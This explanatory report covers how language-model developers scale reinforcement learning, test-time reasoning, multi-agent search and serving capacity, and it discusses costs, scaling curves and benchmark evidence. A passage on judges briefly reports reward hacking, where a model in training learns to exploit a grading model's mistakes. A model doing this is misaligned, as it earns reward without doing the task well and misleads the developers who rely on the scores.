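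Another solution is to keep the generating chips running and send them new parameters while they work. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that this reached about the same final performance as generating in separate batches, but with much less compute, because the chips were idle less often.

Some waiting comes from the tasks themselves rather than the chips. A coding task may require installing software and running a long series of tests before the training software receives a score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for this reason, and that R1 improved only slightly over DeepSeek-V3 on those tasks.

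The model also learns nothing from a lot of the text it generates. If it has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 rollouts will contain no correct answer 85 percent of the time. GRPO then gives every rollout an advantage of zero. In pretraining, by contrast, the model can learn from predicting each token, and the developer can cut the text into pieces of equal length before training starts.

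### Why tasks can run short before chips

RL needs tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. As the model improves, it gets some of them right every time, and those tasks stop being useful. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed problems once the model solved them at least 90 percent of the time, and found that this raised the performance the model could eventually reach. A developer therefore has to keep finding harder tasks.

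*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a study of agents that search for information and write reports, shows how a fixed supply of training tasks can limit the benefit of more compute. With 9,000 tasks, the model averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks after 140 steps. Training beyond roughly one pass through the tasks brought no further gain and sometimes made the model worse. When the researchers doubled the pool to 18,000 tasks, the average reached 69.4 after 280 steps. The improvement is small and comes from one experiment, but it shows that more compute became useful again once there were more tasks.

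Even simple tasks can be expensive to prepare. Building DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 maths problems, cost about $138,000 and used 127,000 GPU-hours, according to *RLVE* (2025). That is more than the 100,000 GPU-hours Khatri and colleagues give for R1-Zero's entire RL run. *RLVE* proposes environments that adjust their problems to the model's ability, and a small model trained on them improved more than one trained on DeepMath for the same number of steps. This helps with maths and puzzles, where software can generate both problems and ways to check the answers. It is less clear how to do the same for legal advice or good writing.

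When answers can't be checked exactly, developers often use another model as the judge. The model in training may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek used a judge based on human preferences for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage because training with it for longer encouraged reward hacking, a problem that more chips would not have solved.

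Companies now expand tasks and compute together. Xiaomi's RL run covered coding, office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity, and used several kinds of agent software. Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2 while making its environments more diverse (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Epoch AI suggests the time needed to build environments is one reason RL compute didn't grow even faster than tenfold every four months.

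### What the scaling curves show

When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of the model's AIME score against the compute used for training. The compute axis was logarithmic, with the numbers removed. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), measured the chart and found that the score rose from about 33 to 66 percent as compute increased a hundredfold. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 showed the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as compute increased ten-thousandfold.

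OpenAI did not say exactly what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25 percent, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining. If so, o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier.

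xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that RL compute had reached the level of pretraining by July 2025, according to Ord. It is hard to fit this with Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the whole run. An equal split would leave 2.5 × 10^26 for pretraining, far below the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok-3. The chart may have measured chip time, in which case RL could have matched pretraining while performing far fewer operations.

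These charts show how one company's training went, but they can't show how much the method mattered. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods under the same conditions. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, keeping back 1,000 to measure its progress. They fitted each run with a curve that rises and then levels off:

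R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems solved after using compute C, R_0 is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling on that share. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B equal to 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, the model makes 90 percent of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99 percent at ten times, so more compute after that adds almost nothing.

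The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer rollouts and larger batches also raised it but slowed early progress, so a method that looked worse in a short experiment could do better in a long one. Other common adjustments mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The researchers combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run. The curve closely predicted the result at 100,000.

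That makes RL more predictable for developers who have stable methods, but the ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues trained on the same problems repeatedly and measured progress on similar ones, so some of the levelling off may reflect the limits of the data. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

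Several studies from 2026 describe the gains with a straight line instead, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. One model trained on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while another trained on maths and code levelled off. Both shapes had fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so a straight line on a company's chart is weak evidence that performance is far from its ceiling.

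Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that scores on the training tasks rose along a straight line and that accuracy on tasks absent from training also improved smoothly, but it gives compute only as a number of steps. Xiaomi reported its costs in dollars. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, MiMo-V2.6-Pro improved from 58.4 to 72.6 over a $2.6 million run, and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash improved from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. RL was clearly still worth paying for at this scale, on tasks much harder than competition maths.

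### Why the early growth could not last

The table shows how quickly RL becomes expensive to expand if it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months while pretraining stays constant.

| Months | RL as a share of pretraining | Extra total compute if RL triples | Extra total compute if RL grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 4 | 10% | 18% | 82% |
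| 8 | 100% | 100% | 450% |
| 12 | 1,000% | 182% | 818% |

At the start, a developer can increase RL compute tenfold for less than many ordinary changes to a pretraining run cost. After eight months, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times larger. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that RL growth would then have to slow to the growth rate of total training compute, which it estimated at about fourfold a year.

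Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the beginning of this period in a January 2025 essay that Epoch quotes. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. RL spending could therefore grow tenfold three or four times before it matched the cost of the largest pretraining runs.

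Published figures show that developers have moved toward RL to different degrees. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's RL used 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 20 percent for R1, but that estimate assumed more operations than the chips could perform in 100,000 H800-hours at their 16-bit speed. Beam's main RL run in 2026 took more than twice as many chip-hours as its pretraining. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's ratio is closer to R1-Zero's. At $2 per H800-hour and 25 percent utilization, its pretraining on 30 trillion tokens would have cost about $17 million, so its RL run added roughly 15 percent to that cost.

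A developer such as Xiaomi can therefore still expand RL cheaply, but one that has reached Beam's proportions can't. The latter has to choose between spending more on RL and more on pretraining, and that choice depends on how much each additional dollar buys.

### Ord's argument and the replies

Ord argues that RL makes poor use of additional compute. He compares OpenAI's RL curve for o1 with a second curve that shows how the finished model's score rises with more inference on each problem. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. The RL curve was only half as steep, so Ord estimates that the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The comparison between o1 and o3 seems to support this, since ten times the RL helped about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

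Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates suggest that an equal gain would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, or, by Ord's ratio, a million times more RL compute. Companies could afford the first millionfold increase in RL because it started from almost nothing and at most doubled the total cost of training. The next would multiply that total by a million. Ord attributes the poor returns to how little RL learns from its compute. A rollout of many thousands of tokens may produce only one right-or-wrong signal, while pretraining gets a correction for every token.

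Ord concluded in October 2025 that another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute might be worthwhile, but that further increases would no longer be cheap. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, an academic version of the essay, he argues that most later gains from reinforcement learning would have to come from longer reasoning. That would raise the cost of every answer, whereas a company pays for training once.

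Ord's central ratio, that going from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times more RL compute, is less certain than it looks. Read literally, the slope of the o1 chart implies about 4,000 times more and the chart with o3 about 7,000, which Ord rounds up. The estimate for a step the size of a GPT generation multiplies this ratio by an uncertain comparison between inference and pretraining, so an error in either can change the result greatly.

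Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar objection to the data, which consist of a few points on charts with missing numbers. It also argues that RL methods have probably improved since o1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of the cost, and ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as a standard GRPO method's. If the o1 curve became twice as steep, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold. ScaleRL was tested at a much smaller scale, so OpenAI may not have seen the same improvement. Still, the comparison shows that Ord's figure describes 2024 methods better than RL in general.

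Epoch agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do some of the time. But RL also lets models do tasks they could not complete with any amount of inference, a benefit that Ord's exchange rate leaves out. Epoch also thinks the higher cost per answer may be temporary. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December, at roughly a third of the cost.

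These replies cast more doubt on Ord's numbers than on his basic point about cost. Better methods and tasks can make each tenfold increase in RL more valuable, but the developer still has to pay for it, and once RL uses more compute than pretraining, each such increase multiplies most of the training budget by ten. His calculation also treats the base model as fixed. If a better base model makes RL more effective, the return on RL depends partly on pretraining.

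### Whether RL adds abilities or draws them out

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the chance to 50 percent, the model becomes far more useful, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024) hardly changes. A higher success rate on single attempts (pass@1) therefore can't show by itself that the model has learned to solve anything new.

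Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, summarises the evidence for and against the view that RL gives models new abilities. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their base models when given a few attempts, but that the base models often caught up when given many. This suggests that RL mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, separately and withheld the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine the functions, an ability they could use in new settings.

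Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same experiments. They used RL to train models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 maths problems. Most often, pass@1 rose while pass@1,024 fell, which means the model became more reliable but lost some solutions it could previously find. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the larger model's training reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark.

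They also compared the strategies that the larger model used before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts. The base model may also have been able to use those strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues prove that making rare strategies more common can raise pass@1,024 without adding any new ones. Even a clear improvement in pass@1,024 is therefore not enough to show that RL gave the model a new ability.

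Whether RL can teach a model an ability at all matters more when deciding how to spend compute. Qu divides problems into those the model can sometimes solve, those where it has the necessary skills but can't combine them, and those where it lacks the skills. In tests on three small models, some that could perform every skill separately still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. Under GRPO, when every rollout in a group fails, none gets an advantage, so the group gives no signal for improvement. After modest training on worked examples of combining the skills, the models occasionally succeeded, and RL then produced large gains.

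Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the connection with pretraining directly. They used chess because they could control the data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and used RL to teach them chess puzzles. By trying 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they arrived at this relationship:

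Score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the RL compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the score when C_RL equals C_ref, and it was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grew mainly with T. More pretraining therefore raised both the score at the reference amount and the gain from further RL.

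With a small total budget, Shen and colleagues got the best results by spending nearly all of it on pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent for their 20-million-parameter model. Their formula gives about 28 percent for the 680-million-parameter model. These are shares of FLOP, and RL's share of the money would be larger. If RL used chips half as efficiently as pretraining, 28 percent of the FLOP would take about 44 percent of the chip time.

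The chess models also showed why different tests of RL give different results. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made very unlikely correct moves more likely, but it also reinforced wrong moves. For the larger models, RL barely improved the rate of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts, and more pretraining was often a better way to raise it.

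The largest budgets in this study were about a million times smaller than those of frontier models, so the percentages don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic should divide their compute. The dependence on pretraining is better supported. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on maths, using checkpoints with 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. The pattern also fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that a larger model reached a higher ceiling.

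RL can still replace some pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods allow a tenfold cut in pretraining for the same performance, which helps explain GPT-5's smaller run. This trade is most attractive while RL is cheap and the base model already has most of the skills it needs. Once RL takes a large part of the budget, a developer gains more by improving the base model as well, because a better base model makes each additional dollar of RL more effective.

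## Spending more compute on each answer

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason at length, but longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive. Test-time compute is the inference compute used for one question or task. A model that writes 30 times as much before answering needs about 30 times as much test-time compute.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams of agents

The most direct way to use more compute is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. Each token builds on the earlier ones, so the model can break a problem into steps, notice an error and go back. But it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Snell, Lee and colleagues trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers to competition maths problems (*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, 2024). With simple repeated revision,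 the model changed about 38 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, so the researchers picked the final answer from all the versions instead of taking the last.

The model can also make many separate attempts at the same question, which can run at the same time. Software then takes the most common answer (a majority vote) or uses a checker to find an answer that passes. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter model needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy with one long chain of reasoning, but could reach it 1.6 times faster with parallel attempts and a vote. Snell and colleagues got their best results on easy questions by revising one answer repeatedly. Hard questions often needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts, probably because a fresh attempt can take a different approach.

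In a team of agents, many copies of the model work on one task and send each other messages. An agent can build on another agent's partial result, which is impossible when attempts are independent. The messages take extra compute because the agents must write and read them.

### Repeated attempts and the checker

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker accepts only correct solutions. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so at least one succeeds about 88 percent of the time. Raising that to 99 percent takes 44 attempts. If the software stops at the first success, with a limit of 20 attempts, it makes about 8.8 attempts on average.

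The gain from repeated attempts is smaller when problems vary in difficulty. If the model has a 20 percent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 10 percent, but 20 attempts solve only 49 percent of all the problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues. A DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. If its chance had been 15.9 percent on every issue, 20 attempts would have solved about 97 percent.

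Several attempts with a cheaper model were better value than one attempt with a more expensive model. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the issues at about 3.6 cents per issue, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24 percent at 13 cents per issue. But the same tests were used to pick out the successful attempts and to grade them, and a programmer with a new bug rarely has such a complete set of tests.

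Now suppose the checker accepts every correct solution but also lets through 5 percent of wrong ones. If p is the chance of success per attempt and f is the share of wrong solutions that pass, then:

Chance that an accepted solution is correct = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being correct, and the checker accepts every correct solution but also 5 percent of wrong ones. If the software stops at the first accepted solution, then after 20 attempts it has accepted a correct one 66 percent of the time, a wrong one 30 percent of the time, and nothing 4 percent of the time. Even unlimited attempts can't raise the share of correct results above 69 percent, because they make it more likely that something passes but don't make the checker more accurate. For a harder problem, where each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, the limit is 17 percent.

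In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this with short programming tasks. They used each task's ordinary tests as the checker, then used a much larger set of tests to look for errors the checker had missed. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

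When Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if compute was free, and was sometimes zero. Problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, so a solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The exact numbers are specific to 2024 models and fairly thin tests, but any checker with false positives creates the same kind of limit.

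Many questions have no automatic checker. When Brown and colleagues increased a small Llama model's attempts at each maths problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when they chose an answer without a checker, by voting or with a scoring model, the share answered correctly rose at best from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and more attempts make that failure more likely.

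### Trading training for test-time compute

A developer can often reach the same performance with less training and more inference, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists estimates from a 2023 survey by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of how much compute each technique could shift between the two. The table converts these estimates from orders of magnitude into multiples.

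| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Removing parameters that matter little | About 10× | About 10× |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40× | 40× |
| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Repeated attempts, expensive checking | 10× | 28× |

One rule of thumb is that cutting training or inference compute tenfold requires somewhat more than a tenfold increase in the other. Epoch AI uses a simplified version to argue that a company should spend similar amounts on both. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Training with 10 units would let it offer the same quality with 10 units of inference, reducing its total from 101 to 20. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of training replace α orders of magnitude of inference,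 total compute is lowest when training's share is α / (α + β). Even if a tenfold increase in training cut inference a hundredfold, training's best share would be only two thirds.

The survey predates reasoning models and gives no range for step-by-step reasoning. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares newer models by training compute and number of tokens used. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. The paper describes this increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.

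The difference in compute is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. The comparison also mixes models from different companies and dates, so better training methods may explain part of the gap. It therefore supports only a rough exchange rate of ten to one on this benchmark.

### Where the exchange breaks down

Heavy use makes the exchange less attractive. Snell and colleagues compared a small model with one about 14 times larger, while keeping the total compute for training and use equal. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use this many times its normal inference compute before it loses its cost advantage:

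M + 3 × (pretraining tokens / inference tokens) × (M − 1)

Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference. For the same total compute as a model 14 times its size, a small model that serves 0.16 tokens for every pretraining token can use 258 times its normal compute on each answer. If it serves 22 tokens for every pretraining token, that falls to 16 times. At low use, extra test-time compute beat the larger model on easy and medium questions. With heavy use or hard questions, the larger model was generally the better choice.

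These results somewhat favoured test-time compute. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, making 2,048 attempts at each, and chose the best method for each level, but their comparison did not count the compute used for sorting. Even so, extra computation barely helped with the hardest questions, because a few hundred attempts change little when the chance of success on each one is almost zero.

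Ruiloba Portilla found that more recent models also reach a limit. In every half-year of releases studied, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens, although that number generally grew over time. Epoch AI likewise expects the exchange between training and inference compute to cover only a few orders of magnitude, even when a developer combines several techniques. The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, gained five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

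### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a case in which the equations for fluid flow break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The agents took 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to write that much. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step.

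OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried. Willison calculates that these would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra, with Navier–Stokes accounting for about $6.5 million. OpenAI's own cost is unknown, since it used a different model and does not pay the public price. The estimate excludes the text that the agents read.

This is an enormous amount of compute for one answer but very little compared with training. A model with a trillion active parameters would use about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP to write 130 billion tokens, or about 0.03 percent of a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

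It is unclear how much of the success came from the size of the agent team. OpenAI reported no comparison with a smaller team, and it cited a "step change" in the model's performance as one reason for attempting the problem. Its researchers also helped by carrying key ideas from one group of agents to another, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The problem was well suited to large-scale search because Lean could check the finished proof.

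### How much of the progress comes from longer computation

Benchmark scores often rise by a similar number of points each time test-time compute grows tenfold. o1's score rose from about 20 to 80 percent with a hundredfold increase, or about 9 points per doubling in the middle of the range. Ord finds that such a rise is common among reasoning models, including several families of OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle benchmark. But he points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that simple repeated attempts can produce much the same line when the compute axis is logarithmic, so a steady rise doesn't show that the model is using the compute cleverly.

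In October 2025, Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement from the first reasoning models. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably its starting point. Ord plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then read off what it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. Any improvement at that length came from training alone, and the rest needed longer answers.

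| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the full gain required about 30 times as many tokens. An earlier Epoch AI analysis attributed about half the gain to training, partly because it assumed that Claude 3.7 with reasoning switched off used no extra tokens, when its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's.

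Ord's evidence comes from one pair of models. The 82 percent is the part of the gain that someone has to pay for at every use. Claude 3.7 could use 30 times as many tokens productively because RL had taught it to, as Ord acknowledges, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could have achieved that part without RL.

The extra cost also shrinks with later models. In Ord's comparisons, GPT-5 matched o3's scores on two benchmarks with about a third of the tokens, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison showed an even larger drop. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls by a median factor of 73 a year. The rate is very uncertain, since a weighted average gives a factor of 27 without the score level that o1 distorts and 32,000 with it.

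Rising spending per task can also mean that the tasks are getting larger. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord notes that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has grown exponentially, and asks how the cost has changed. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the cost with what a person would charge. Suppose an agent completes a $100 job for $5, and its successor completes a $1,000 job for $50. The successor uses ten times as much compute but still costs 5% of what a person would charge. If it cost $500, much of the improvement would have come from heavier spending.

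Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented numbers, so they can't show whether it is right. Ord is probably right that longer reasoning produced most of the first jump in scores, but developers have since made the same scores much cheaper to reach, which is stronger evidence for Redwood's view.

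### Paying once or paying every time

A company pays for training once but pays for test-time compute with every answer, so the cheaper choice depends on how many answers the model gives. Suppose $100 million of extra training would bring the same improvement as longer reasoning that adds 9 cents to the cost of each answer. Longer reasoning is cheaper up to about 1.1 billion answers, and training is cheaper after that. A company with hundreds of millions of users therefore has good reason to train a better model, while someone who needs a single proof is better off paying for longer reasoning.

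Training also improves every copy of the model. In a simple mathematical model from Epoch AI, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is probably close to 1. Doubling inference compute doubles output by running twice as many copies. Doubling training compute as well would probably roughly quadruple output, because each copy would also produce more with the same compute.

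A developer can turn some of the recurring cost into a one-off cost by training the next model on the expensive answers, as Snell and colleagues suggested in 2024. Ruiloba Portilla argues that falling inference costs have made this more practical, though public data can't show how much companies do it.

Until then, the best performance goes to whoever can pay for it. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people no longer all had access to the same AI product. He cited a new OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the existing one.

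### Whether an expensive capability is a lead

An expensive capability matters most when it only has to succeed once. A company needs to find a proof or a better training method only once, so it could gain a lasting advantage from a result that cost millions of dollars. For coding help or customer service, a capability that costs more than a human worker has little commercial value.

The lead is also weaker if rivals can get the same result by using more inference. At the exchange rates above, a company with a tenth of the leader's training compute might match it on some tasks by using around ten times as many tokens. Needing those extra tokens would be a serious handicap in a mass market but a minor one in pursuing a single valuable discovery. More inference won't close the gap on tasks beyond the weaker model's range.

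Such leads may not last long. If the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 27 to 73 each year, a task that is ten times too expensive today becomes affordable in about six to eight months. Those rates come from ordinary benchmarks and may not hold for problems as hard as Navier–Stokes.

The Navier–Stokes result also depended on being able to act quickly. OpenAI began on September 1 after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and its agents produced a solution four days later. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both companies' models. OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they released it, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. To finish in 88 hours, OpenAI had to generate an average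 of about 410,000 tokens a second, which required many chips at short notice as well as a strong model.

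## Capacity to serve users

The compute a company needs for its customers depends on how many answers it gives as well as on the compute behind each one:

Serving compute per day = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × compute per token

Suppose 50 million people each give a model five tasks a day, and each task takes 4,000 tokens, counting prompt and reply. The model then processes one trillion tokens a day. With 100 billion active parameters, as in the earlier example, it uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day. After 60 days, serving has used as much compute as the model's training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

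Longer tasks shorten this period. If the same people switch to agents that process 100,000 tokens per task, the total rises to 25 trillion tokens a day, and the compute used for serving matches the training compute in less than two and a half days. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, or about 100 trillion a day, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). At that rate, serving the example model would match its training compute in 14 hours, though Google probably handles many of these requests with much smaller models.

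Token counts can also exaggerate the compute used, because agents reread so much. An agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step. The company running the model can store its calculations for that history and reuse them, so the cached tokens skip most of the arithmetic. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents are mostly rereading what they have already seen. If a request has 25,000 input tokens, 80 percent of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens, the model does the full calculation for only 6,000 of the 26,000 tokens. With requests like this, a trillion tokens a day would take about 260 days to match the training run, instead of 60.

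### Reading the prompt and generating the reply

Serving has two stages. In prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens together and store intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recalculating them later. In decoding, the model generates its reply one token at a time, as it does in RL rollouts, and the chips fetch both the parameters and the KV cache for every token. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, usually limits decoding.

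Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Doing this separately for every user would be very wasteful. Instead, the rack handles many users in a batch, reading the parameters once to generate the next token for all of them. For a batch of B users, the whole job takes roughly:

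- Memory time ≈ 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds
- Arithmetic time ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds

Reading the parameters 1,000 times takes up almost all of the 869 milliseconds, and it takes the same time for any number of users. The rest of the memory time is spent reading each user's KV cache. With chunked prefill, the rack can process new prompts while it waits for memory, so a batch takes about as long as the slower of the prompt processing and the memory reads.

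With 100 users, the job takes 0.92 seconds and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 users, it takes 1.3 seconds and the rack generates about 667,000. Beyond 870 users, the rack is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic, so adding users slows everyone's replies without increasing the total tokens generated per second. A company with steady heavy traffic can therefore serve each token much more cheaply than one whose racks run well below capacity.

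Real systems are slower than their chips' advertised specifications imply. Epoch's calculation best matched 111 test runs when Epoch assumed that chips reached 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Companies recover some of this loss with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. With both effects included, it estimates about 400,000 output tokens a second per rack.

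Epoch then estimated how much the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with this model.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Total output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Making the prompt 16 times longer cuts output 40-fold. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote an average of 410,000 tokens a second. A model of Kimi's size could match that rate on about one rack with short prompts, but would need around 40 racks with prompts of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's model was probably larger, so these figures are only a guide to the scale.

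### Why newer racks are better at serving

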